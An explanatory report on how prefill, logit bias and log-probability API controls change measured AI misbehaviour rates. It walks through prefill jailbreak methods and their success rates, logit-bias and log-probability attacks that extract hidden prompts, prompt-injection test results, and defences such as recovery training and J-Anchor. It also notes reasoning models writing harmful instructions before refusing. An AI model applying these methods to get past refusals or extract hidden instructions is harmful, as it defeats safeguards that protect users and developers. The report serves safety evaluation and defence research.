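# Prefill, logit bias and log-probabilities in the scope of AI propensity tests

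## What do prefill, logit bias and log-probabilities do, and what does a propensity test measure?

Prefill, logit bias and log-probabilities are low-level features that some companies offer customers through an API, the interface by which a customer's program sends requests to a language model and gets replies. Prefill lets the customer write the first words of the model's reply. Logit bias lets the customer make chosen words more or less likely. Log-probabilities are returned with the text and give the probability of each word in it. People who use a chatbot through a website rarely encounter these features. Programmers use them mostly for routine tasks, such as getting an answer in a format that other software can read.

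The controls matter to safety because they can greatly change how often a model misbehaves, which developers and outside evaluators now measure. A model that almost never helps with fraud under ordinary conditions may do so far more often when someone else has written the start of its reply. Anyone who publishes a misbehaviour rate therefore has to decide which settings to count.

### Where the controls act

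A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, it takes in all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Then the model scores the whole vocabulary again, with the new token as part of its input. This repeats until the sampler draws an end-of-reply token or the reply reaches a length limit.

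Prefill skips the first rounds of this loop. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write x for the request and ŷ₁ … ŷₖ for the k tokens that the caller has fixed. The first token the model produces for itself is then number k + 1, and the sampler draws it from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Prefill changes only the text the model continues from, not its parameters or the sampler. It also serves as a jailbreak, because safety training often teaches the model to give refusal tokens a high probability at the start of its reply to a harmful request. If the caller has already written an agreeable opening, the reply is past the point where a refusal was most likely.

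In everyday use, prefill can control the format of a reply or keep a model in character. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to advise customers who wanted JSON data to prefill an opening brace, so that the model would output the data without an introduction. For long role-plays, it suggested prefilling the character's name in square brackets. In its example, Claude is supposed to be playing Sherlock Holmes but, fifty turns into the conversation, has started to talk like an AI assistant again. Prefilling "[Sherlock Holmes]" returns it to character. Anthropic's current guide, *Using the Messages API*, includes a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The caller prefills "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token, and the model returns "C". Instructing the model to answer with only a letter usually works too, but unlike prefill, it doesn't guarantee how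 the reply starts. Only older models still accept prefill.

Logit bias acts one step later in the loop, between the scores and the softmax. The caller names a token and a number b, and the API OpenAI provides adds b to that token's score before sampling. The effect on the probability follows from the softmax. Write S for the sum in the denominator, so that the token starts with probability p = e^z / S. Adding b multiplies the token's own term by e^b and leaves every other term alone, which makes the new probability e^b·e^z / (S − e^z + e^b·e^z). Dividing top and bottom by S gives

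p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

when the caller biases only that one token. Another way to put it is that the bias multiplies the token's odds by e^b. The other tokens shrink to make room but keep their proportions to one another.

Suppose a user asks the model to finish the sentence "To reheat the soup, use a", and the model gives the token " wok" a probability of 0.1%. A bias of 5 multiplies its odds by about 148, and the wok comes up in about 13% of replies. With a bias of 10 it comes up in about 96%. A token that was already a fair candidate needs much less of a push:

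| Bias b | Token that starts at 0.1% | Token that starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0007% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 13% | 98% |
| 10 | 96% | 99.99% |

These figures assume a temperature of 1. Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 magnifies the bias along with every other difference between scores. At a temperature of zero, the sampler takes the top-scoring token, so a bias affects the choice at that position only if it changes which token scores highest.

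OpenAI accepts logit bias values from −100 to 100 on the models that support the setting. A value of −100 almost bans a token and a value of 100 almost forces it, but a word can still appear after one of its tokens is banned. OpenAI's example sets "time" to −100 both with and without a leading space, since these are different tokens, and warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or split into several tokens. Biasing a token that forms part of a word can also affect other words that contain it. A positive bias applies throughout the reply, so the favoured word may keep appearing, and OpenAI suggests a smaller value if the model repeats itself. Customers use logit bias to steer vocabulary. For example, if "pot" is discouraged, a sentence about making soup might end in "saucepan".

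Log-probabilities describe a response without changing it. The API reports the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, usually along with the values for a few likely alternatives. A value of 0 means 100%, and the 0.1% wok would appear as about −6.9. Adding the values over a passage gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole passage. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) demonstrates this feature by sorting headlines into categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, or 97%, and put "Sports" at 1.4%. A newspaper's software could file a headline automatically when one category is this probable and send closer calls to an editor. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes accepting an answer only above a set confidence, such as 90%, or asking for human review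 when the top two candidates are too close. Together AI, which hosts models for others, lists content moderation and the ranking of autocomplete suggestions among the common applications.

A high token probability does not mean that the answer is correct. In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, the model had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question. The article covered the question only in part, but the model replied "True" with a probability of 99.6%. The probability describes the model's next token, which is useful to safety testers because a readout can show a rare token that they would otherwise expect to see only once in a thousand runs. However, OpenAI's guide allows for at most five candidates at each position and Together AI's for twenty, so a token with a probability of 0.1% may not be listed.

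### Unfinished replies and invented ones

People use the word "prefill" for two different things. One is a partial-turn prefill, in which the caller writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. In a harmless example adapted from an experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a model to choose between indie games and blockbusters. Without a prefill, the model picks indie games. If the caller starts the reply with "Blockbusters, because nothing else has the", the model has to continue from "the". It may keep arguing for blockbusters, or it may finish the sentence and then change its answer.

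In a full-turn prefill, the caller writes a complete reply for the model, such as "I'd go with blockbusters", and follows it with a new user message asking for a final answer. The model then writes a new reply to a conversation in which it appears to have already chosen blockbusters. This requires no special feature. By default, Anthropic's API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation every time and can send one that never happened. Anthropic tells customers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves.

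Anthropic uses the term "prefill" inconsistently. Its customer guide uses the word only for assistant text at the end of a request and excludes assistant messages anywhere else. The system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, calls those other messages "full-turn prefill". It describes partial-turn prefill, in which the model continues an unfinished reply, as the more powerful of the two, and says outside users generally cannot use it with Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. So a model described as not supporting prefill may reject unfinished replies but still accept complete ones that it didn't write.

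An unfinished reply is probably more powerful because a full-turn prefill gives the model a new first token, and with it a new chance to refuse or reconsider, while a partial-turn prefill makes it continue from the middle of a sentence. Wang and colleagues found that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, did respond differently to the two. From 1,527 trivial either-or questions, they kept those that a model answered the same way through seven rewordings, then planted text in its voice. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from outside. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the planted opinion but later disowned the text in 28% of trials with an unfinished reply, compared with 4% with an invented earlier turn. It dropped the planted opinion but still claimed the text as its own in 12% of trials with the unfinished reply and 28% with the invented turn.

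The questions were deliberately about harmless topics such as video games, so that a refusal of harmful content could not be mistaken for recognition of foreign text. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat a planted plan to commit fraud, but they are a reason to report the two kinds of prefill separately.

### Tendencies, rates and configurations

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the usual distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation but still choose worse ones because it favours one gender or age group, and a capability test would miss this.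 In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet their legal duties, the European Union also asks them to look beyond capabilities for sources of risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives propensities as one of its examples of such sources.

A propensity test usually runs a model many times through each of a set of scenarios, and a person or another model judges the transcripts. The misbehaviour rate is the share of runs that show the unwanted behaviour. A run's configuration is the full set of conditions it takes place under: the model version, the prompts, the tools, sampling settings such as temperature, and any API controls in use. Changing one condition sometimes changes another. For example, on the Claude models that accept a partial-turn prefill, the API switches off extended thinking (reasoning the model writes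 before it answers) whenever a request contains one. If an evaluator compares a prefilled run with an ordinary run that used extended thinking, the runs therefore differ in both prefill and thinking.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to simple rates for related reasons. A single summary figure depends on the mix of situations in the test, and it can conflate a tendency with a lack of skill or a refusal mechanism. They instead place a model on a scale, for example from reckless to overcautious. Each test question has a band on that scale within which a model should succeed. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than a model in between, which takes the 50% chance. The model's estimated position is the one that best explains its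 pattern of successes and failures. This estimate depends less than a rate does on which questions are in the test, but it still depends on the model's configuration. The researchers moved models up and down the scale by changing their prompts, so a position, like a rate, describes a model under stated conditions.

The prompt injection tests in the Opus 4.8 system card give a clear example of how much test conditions can change a measured rate. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, in the hope that the model will obey them. Professional testers prepared 129 web environments, and Anthropic made ten attempts in each. The rates below are for one model facing one set of attacks. An environment counts as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt in it worked.

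| Claude Opus 4.8, browser use | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Without thinking | 17.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Anthropic could truthfully have described this model's weakness to such attacks with any figure from zero to 62.8%. The figure depends partly on the configuration (thinking, safeguards) and partly on the unit of counting. A reader also can't predict whether a setting will raise or lower it. Thinking made the model easier to attack in the browser, but in a separate test, in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface without safeguards, an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in 50% of cases with thinking and 64% without. That test had only 14 cases, so the difference is two cases and may be noise.

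These figures measure how often an adversary's attacks succeed, and a propensity test often has no adversary. Anthropic also reports that two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, behave more consistently than less capable Claude models when testers reword the same situation. But the model still writes its own first token after a reworded prompt, and the low-level controls interfere at that point.

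Their effect on a rate is easy to see if one splits the rate by how the reply opens. The chance of misbehaviour is the chance of each possible opening times the chance of misbehaviour after that opening, added up over all openings:

P(misbehaviour) = Σₒ P(opening o) · P(misbehaviour | opening o)

A hypothetical model begins its response with a particular token 0.1% of the time. It misbehaves in 60% of runs that begin with that token and never in other runs. Under ordinary settings its misbehaviour rate is therefore 0.06%, or six runs in ten thousand. Adding a logit bias of 5 to the token raises the rate to about 8%, and a bias of 10 raises it to about 57%. Prefilling the token raises it to 60%. Reading log-probabilities leaves the rate at 0.06%, though the tester might discover the bad opening that way. All of these figures are correct measurements of the same model. The prefill result shows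 how often the model misbehaves once it has produced the token, which is useful to know but differs from how often it misbehaves under ordinary settings.

Now suppose the developer has set a red line of 1%, the level of misbehaviour that a model must not exceed if it is to be released or kept in use. The imaginary model is well below the line with ordinary settings and far above it with prefill or a strong logit bias. More sampling can't settle whether the model passes, because that depends on the deployment space, the set of configurations in which people can use the model after release. The test is supposed to draw its conditions from this space.

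According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires methods of drawing out a model's behaviour that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects the model to be used. These two criteria can lead to different tests. The expected user prefills a response to get tidy JSON, while a misuser uses whichever opening works. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the misuser controls every setting, including those the developer never offered. Developers also draw the boundary of what they test differently from one test to the next. The browser tests in the Opus 4.8 system card cover the model with and without its external safeguards, while the alignment assessment in the same document mostly examines the model by itself and leaves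 out the safeguards' effects. Both choices are defensible, and readers who know about them can allow for them. A red line needs a firmer boundary, including a decision on which of the three controls to test, because the same model can pass or fail depending on where it falls.

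## How have these controls been used in jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. Prefill is an unusually simple method, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model often continues it. Attackers have mostly used logit bias and log-probabilities to support other methods. Published success rates for prefill range from 0.5% to nearly 100%, depending heavily on what each researcher asked for and how they counted successes.

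### Why the first few words matter

The usual explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, it opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. They then prefilled refusals into the base version of the model, which had no safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% with the best of the openings they tried. A base model that starts by refusing therefore looks almost as safe as a trained one, and training can produce the same appearance of safety just by teaching a model to open with a refusal.

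The researchers also computed both versions' next-token probabilities at each position in the same harmful answers. They compared the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

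This leaves an opening for prefill. As with the hypothetical model earlier, the probability of a harmful answer h₁ … hₙ to a request x depends on how likely its opening is:

P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and anyone who prefills h₁ removes that factor.

Ordinary training does little to shrink the second factor. Example refusals don't usually begin with part of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the continuation that would be penalized. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens.

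Those results are for an old model, but later work found the same pattern. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tested small models with standard safety fine-tuning. Without prefill, about 6% of attacks succeeded on Gemma2-2B and 3% on Llama3.1-8B. With prefill, the average success rates were 65% and 43%.

Getting past the refusal doesn't fully explain why the attack works, since the model could still change course a sentence later. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) suggests that it usually doesn't because its original training taught it to continue any text coherently. Once a response begins by agreeing to a harmful request, the most likely continuation is an answer, even if the request alone would most likely have led to a refusal.

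*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this idea on small open-weight models. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a short prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefilled words, and did the same in a base model that had no safety training. In the base model, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other words left it at 64%. The prefill was evidently increasing harmful content even without a trained refusal to overcome, which supports the idea that most of its effect is ordinary text continuation.

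Kwon's results also suggest that "the first few tokens" should include more than the very first. Artificially strengthening the model's internal signal of harm over the first half of a short response restored refusals in 42% of cases, compared with 6% over the second half, even at double strength. The main experiments used very small models. Larger models were somewhat more resistant to the same prefill, with a 7-billion-parameter model still refusing 24% of harmful requests and a 14-billion-parameter model refusing 15%.

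### Fifty models and 115 attempts

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published the largest study of prefill attacks on open-weight models. They tested 50 models from six developers, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama, GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 and GLM. Their main dataset was ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, for a total of 115 attempts per request.

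Two other language models judged the responses without seeing the prefill, so they could not mistake the attacker's words for the tested model's. One scored how much the response would help someone to do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other labelled it harmful or not. In the main results, an attempt counted as a success only if the first judge scored it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. The researchers also sent every request 115 times without a prefill. This baseline matters because some models will eventually answer a harmful request if someone keeps asking.

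For most of the large recent models, the success rate of the best single kind of prefill ranged from 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) to over 90% (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct). With all 23 kinds available, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was the most robust. The best single kind succeeded on about 32% of requests to it, and all kinds together succeeded on 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

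Prefill accounts for only part of these results. Without any prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts, so prefill can have added at most 17 percentage points to its total. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without prefill, and prefill accounted for most of their totals.

Success also depended on the choice of prefill. Across six large models, the most effective kind had an average success rate of 73.7%, compared with 19.6% for a generic agreement. An evaluator who tried only a generic agreement would have judged these models much safer than they were. Tailoring prefills to a particular model sometimes worked even better, raising the best result on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32% to 55%.

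Several reasoning models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful jailbreaks. That makes sense for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read the reasoning. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would expose less, so a test of the same model there could reasonably give a lower success rate. Whether the model reasons at all can affect the success rate even more. With GPT-OSS-120B, jailbreaks succeeded on 25% of requests in a setting where the model still reasoned first and on at least 99% in one where it didn't.

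The other decision was to count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt worked. Suppose one kind of prefill, with its five variants, succeeds on 74% of requests. The share of individual runs that were harmful could be anywhere from 14.8%, if only one variant worked on each of those requests, to 74%, if all five did. The range is much wider with all 115 attempts, where a success rate of 100% is compatible with harmful answers in fewer than 1% of runs. The attack success rate is a good measure of whether a persistent attacker will get something useful, but nobody can convert between it and the misbehaviour rate per run without the results of the individual attempts.

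The successes are also limited evidence of harm. The requests were mostly for general information and needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. Skipping the reasoning stage also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics score from a baseline of 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the kind of prefill. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning, lost little or nothing with most kinds of prefill.

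Someone with an open-weight model can also get past its refusals in other ways, such as by editing its parameters. Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with "uncensored" versions of three models, which other people had edited in this way to remove refusals. These versions answered between 78.2% and 98.3% of the harmful requests within five tries, roughly the same as prefill when all kinds of prefill were available.

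### Why Trend Micro found much lower rates

Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested prefill on commercial and open-weight models and found far lower success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable, with the attack succeeding in 15.7% of attempts, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest nonzero rate, at 0.5%. Three other models scored zero because the service in front of them rejected the prefill before it reached them.

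Dotsinski and Eustratiadis provide a useful third comparison. They tried just three simple prefills on three small open-weight models and counted a request as lost if any of the three worked. That was enough for 22% of requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. (They also recount some older results: earlier researchers had combined prefill with optimised prompts to jailbreak the whole Claude family of the time, and prefills refined over repeated attempts had passed 99% on several models, some of them closed.)

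| | Struppek and colleagues | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that received prefills | 50 open-weight | 3 small open-weight | 7, of which 3 self-hosted |
| Requests | 179, mainly about weapons | 100, on mixed harms | Malicious code and leaks of hidden instructions |
| Prefills per request | 115 | 3 | 14 |
| What counts as a success | Any attempt on a request | Any attempt on a request | Each attempt separately |
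| Success rate | 75% to nearly 100% on large recent models | 22% to 99% | 0.5% to 15.7% |

The protections around commercial models can't be the main reason for the gap, because three of the seven models that accepted Do's prefills were open-weight models running on the company's own infrastructure, and they scored no higher than 3.3%. The choice of models can't be the main reason either, because one of those three was Qwen3-32B, and Struppek and colleagues found the Qwen3 family highly vulnerable across its sizes.

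Scoring explains part of it. Do made 420 attempts per model and divided the successes by 420. If those were 30 requests tried in 14 ways, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell on at least 5 requests and perhaps on all 30. By the any-attempt rule, its score would be somewhere between 17% and 100%. That could close the gap completely. The 14 successes on Qwen3-32B could have touched at most 14 requests, or 47%, which is still only about half of what the other two studies would lead one to expect. (Do's description of the test actually implies 840 attempts, with 30 requests for each of two aims, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

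The requests must account for some of the remaining difference. Half of Do's test involved getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives it. A prefilled agreement doesn't help much if the model then makes up plausible instructions, and in one of Do's examples the model invented part of what it "leaked". The requests for malicious code are closer to those in the other studies, but writing a short exploit is a different task from giving advice about chemical weapons. Do doesn't explain how the software recognised a success, which makes the comparison harder.

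The models may also not have continued from some of the prefills. In another of Do's examples, GPT-4o received the beginning of a JSON object and wrote a new one instead of finishing it. This suggests that the service treated the text as a completed message and let the model start a new reply. If so, the test used a full-turn prefill, which gives the model another chance to refuse. Do's most effective attacks combined a prefilled opening with invented earlier replies, so the overall rate mixes the two kinds of prefill.

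Trend Micro sells the scanner that Do used, and the article recommends it to readers. The company has an interest in showing that the problem is real, but that interest is unlikely to have lowered the measured rates. A more serious weakness is that Do reports no results without prefill, so readers can't tell how many of the 66 successes on Gemini would have happened without it.

The low figures are therefore not good evidence that prefill is weak against commercial models or that Struppek and colleagues exaggerated. Do's per-attempt rates are closer in form to a misbehaviour rate, but they concern different behaviour and combine 14 quite different attacks.

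### What logit bias and log-probabilities have contributed

Logit bias can exploit the same weakness as prefill. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reviews older attacks that made refusal words less likely and agreeable ones more likely early in the reply, and others that steered the model towards low-ranked tokens. These attacks needed less access than those that calculate directly from a model's parameters, but they depended on seeing or changing token probabilities and could become less effective when an API hid those probabilities. Changing only sampling settings, such as temperature, was enough to jailbreak some early models. Qi and colleagues used this method to get harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of one set of requests.

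These past jailbreaks are weak evidence of how current models would respond to logit bias. It may be a clumsier tool than prefill, because a bias against one refusal word leaves the model free to refuse in other words, and a bias in favour of a word applies throughout the reply. But logit bias can change more than a word or two. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen and Wagner (2026) learned a single set of biases and added it at every step, which improved models' results on mathematics and reasoning tests without changing their parameters. Another fixed set of biases might make a model behave worse, and that would be worth measuring.

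Attackers can use log-probabilities to measure how close a jailbreak attempt came to working, although log-probabilities can't themselves make a model misbehave. A refusal that was 99.9% likely and one that was 60% likely can look identical in the text. An attacker who sees the log-probabilities can tell that the second prompt is more promising and work on that one.

The other use is to extract information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how someone with access to log-probabilities can reconstruct a hidden prompt. In its example, an OpenAI API reported only the top token's probability, but callers could combine this with logit bias to work out the probabilities of other tokens.

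Logit bias can reveal tokens' scores even when an API returns no probabilities. Earlier methods could recover the differences between scores from the text alone, by observing which token the model chose under different biases. Those differences determine the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the scores themselves from tiny rounding effects. Their method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running models, although the model was very small. These methods are not jailbreaks, but a provider that stops returning log-probabilities and keeps logit bias may still reveal much of the same information.

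### Defences and the prefill attack rate

The simplest defence is to reject unfinished replies at the API, as some providers do. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on that, so researchers have tried to make the models themselves more resistant.

Qi and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This reduced the success rate of forty-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general usefulness. The model learned to lower the second factor in the equation above as well as the first.

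Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, took a related approach called consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way with and without some disturbance. To measure their results, they defined the prefill attack rate as the compliance that prefill adds:

PAR = P(comply | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ) − P(comply | x)

Subtracting the compliance rate without prefill shows how much the prefill contributes, but hides how the model behaves overall. If prefill raises one model's compliance from 2% to 54% and another's from 40% to 92%, both have a prefill attack rate of 52%. A defence could improve the score by making the model more compliant without prefill. Reporting both compliance rates along with the difference is safer.

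In the most successful version of the training, the researchers took the model's predictions from just before the prefill, when it was about to refuse, and trained it to make similar predictions at every later point in the prefill. The attack's success rate fell from 52% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to zero on Gemma-3-27B, while Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59.4% to 58.6%.

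Versions of the training that tried to match the model's internal states while it read the request didn't work, and one made Gemma much worse, at 80%. They failed because there was no difference for the training to correct. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal states during the request are identical whether or not a prefill follows.

The zeros come from 50 pairs of requests and prefills. If none of 50 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is far below 52%, but it wouldn't establish that a model is below a red line of 1%. The starting rate also varied within the study. In another part, the same Gemma model began with a prefill attack rate of 52% instead of 36%, apparently because the harmful requests came from a different set.

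Robustness to one attack doesn't guarantee robustness to others. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma to stay calm after repeated rejection, the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 52% to 40%, but that of ordinary jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) intervenes while the model is running, without changing its parameters. The researchers tracked two internal signals, one associated with refusing and the other with recognising harm. During a successful prefill, the refusal signal fell almost to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed clearly above that level. J-Anchor records both signals just before the reply begins. If they suggest that the request is risky, it raises the refusal signal again whenever that signal falls, both during the prefill and afterwards.

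The researchers compared this with earlier defences, including the one in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which makes the model reassess the safety of its reply at intervals. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Short prefill succeeds | 500-token prefill succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
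|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| Recovery training (Qi and colleagues) | 0.3% | 60.1% | 10.0% |
| Repeated safety check (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| J-Anchor (Yang and colleagues) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

The second row shows why testing only short prefills can be misleading. Recovery training appears completely successful until the prefill reaches 500 tokens. In their original experiment, Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, which may be why the protection failed at longer prefills.

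J-Anchor did well on most of the other models too, though long prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of the same requests with Qwen3-8B. J-Anchor also made some models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, refused 17.0% of one set, up from 11.7%. How J-Anchor compares with the alternatives depends partly on the judge. According to the main judge, Gemma 4 refused 60.4% of harmless requests with the repeated safety check and 16.0% with J-Anchor. A second judge put the figures at 12.8% and 15.6%, which reverses the order.

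J-Anchor's main weakness is that it does nothing unless it first flags a request as risky. The researchers tested this with 100 conversations in which an attacker approached the harmful subject gradually and then added a long prefill. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of them, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It did not switch on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

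Other researchers are trying to change what safety training teaches. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* describes a method that, on most of the models tested, lost less of its effect under prefill than standard fine-tuning did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) leaves the early tokens with most of the influence over the reply, but uses them to assess the request explicitly and then make a decision that governs the rest.

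A company that hosts a model can use any of these methods and keep them in place. Open-weight models are much less protected, because anyone who downloads one can run it without J-Anchor. Defences built into the parameters are harder to remove, but not necessarily by much. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their recovery training made the model's defences somewhat more durable, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them.

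## Which providers have restricted or removed these controls, and why?

Anthropic has left partial-turn prefill out of its new models since February 2026. OpenAI doesn't document an equivalent and has restricted log-probabilities on models that reason before they answer. Both companies still accept full-turn prefill, although Anthropic now limits some forms of it. The table shows what an ordinary API customer can do in early December 2026.

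| Provider | Models | Partial-turn prefill | Full-turn prefill | Logit bias | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes, with thinking off | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Fable 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes, with limits on editing for newer accounts | No | No |
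| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | No | Yes, with limits on editing for all accounts | No | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Not documented | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Not documented | Yes | Unclear | Only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Not documented | Yes | Unclear | No |

### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic still recommended prefill in its customer documentation in November 2025, saying that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Prefill worked only with extended thinking off.

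Anthropic removed prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Later models also lack it, and Haiku 5.5 extended the change to Anthropic's line of small, fast models in October. On these models, a request that ends with an unfinished reply now fails. In a forum thread called *Discourse AI*, a user whose chatbot had worked with Claude 4.5 posted the error message, which includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message." Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the models' reasoning, says the API rejects prefill on these models whether thinking is on or off.

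Older models still accept prefill, but Anthropic is retiring them. It retired Opus 4.1 in August and set 30 November as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5, which leaves Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives one reason for the change, which is that the company's models are now intelligent enough and follow instructions well enough to make prefill unnecessary for most of its uses. This explains why customers can manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic removed it, since a company can leave a redundant feature in place.

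Anthropic may have removed prefill to prevent misuse, since prefill allowed an unusually simple jailbreak. Its list of former uses for prefill includes getting around unnecessary refusals, which is the same technique applied to a harmless request. But this motive is an inference, because Anthropic's explanation to customers doesn't mention jailbreaks.

There may also be an engineering reason for removing prefill. A model that thinks first writes its reasoning before its reply, so the reasoning has no obvious place if the customer has already started the reply. Forced tool use, a setting that makes the model call a tool, causes a similar problem. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, explains that forcing a tool call makes the model skip its thinking and put its reasoning in the call instead. Anthropic also withdrew that setting, starting with Fable 5.1 in September.

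Opus 4.6 runs with thinking off by default and still rejects prefill, so incompatibility with thinking can't be the whole explanation. But Anthropic may have expected later models to think all the time, as Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 do, and decided not to maintain a feature those models couldn't use. Anthropic has also been removing other low-level settings. Since Opus 4.7, its new models have rejected any temperature other than the default, and the API version released on 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature on any model.

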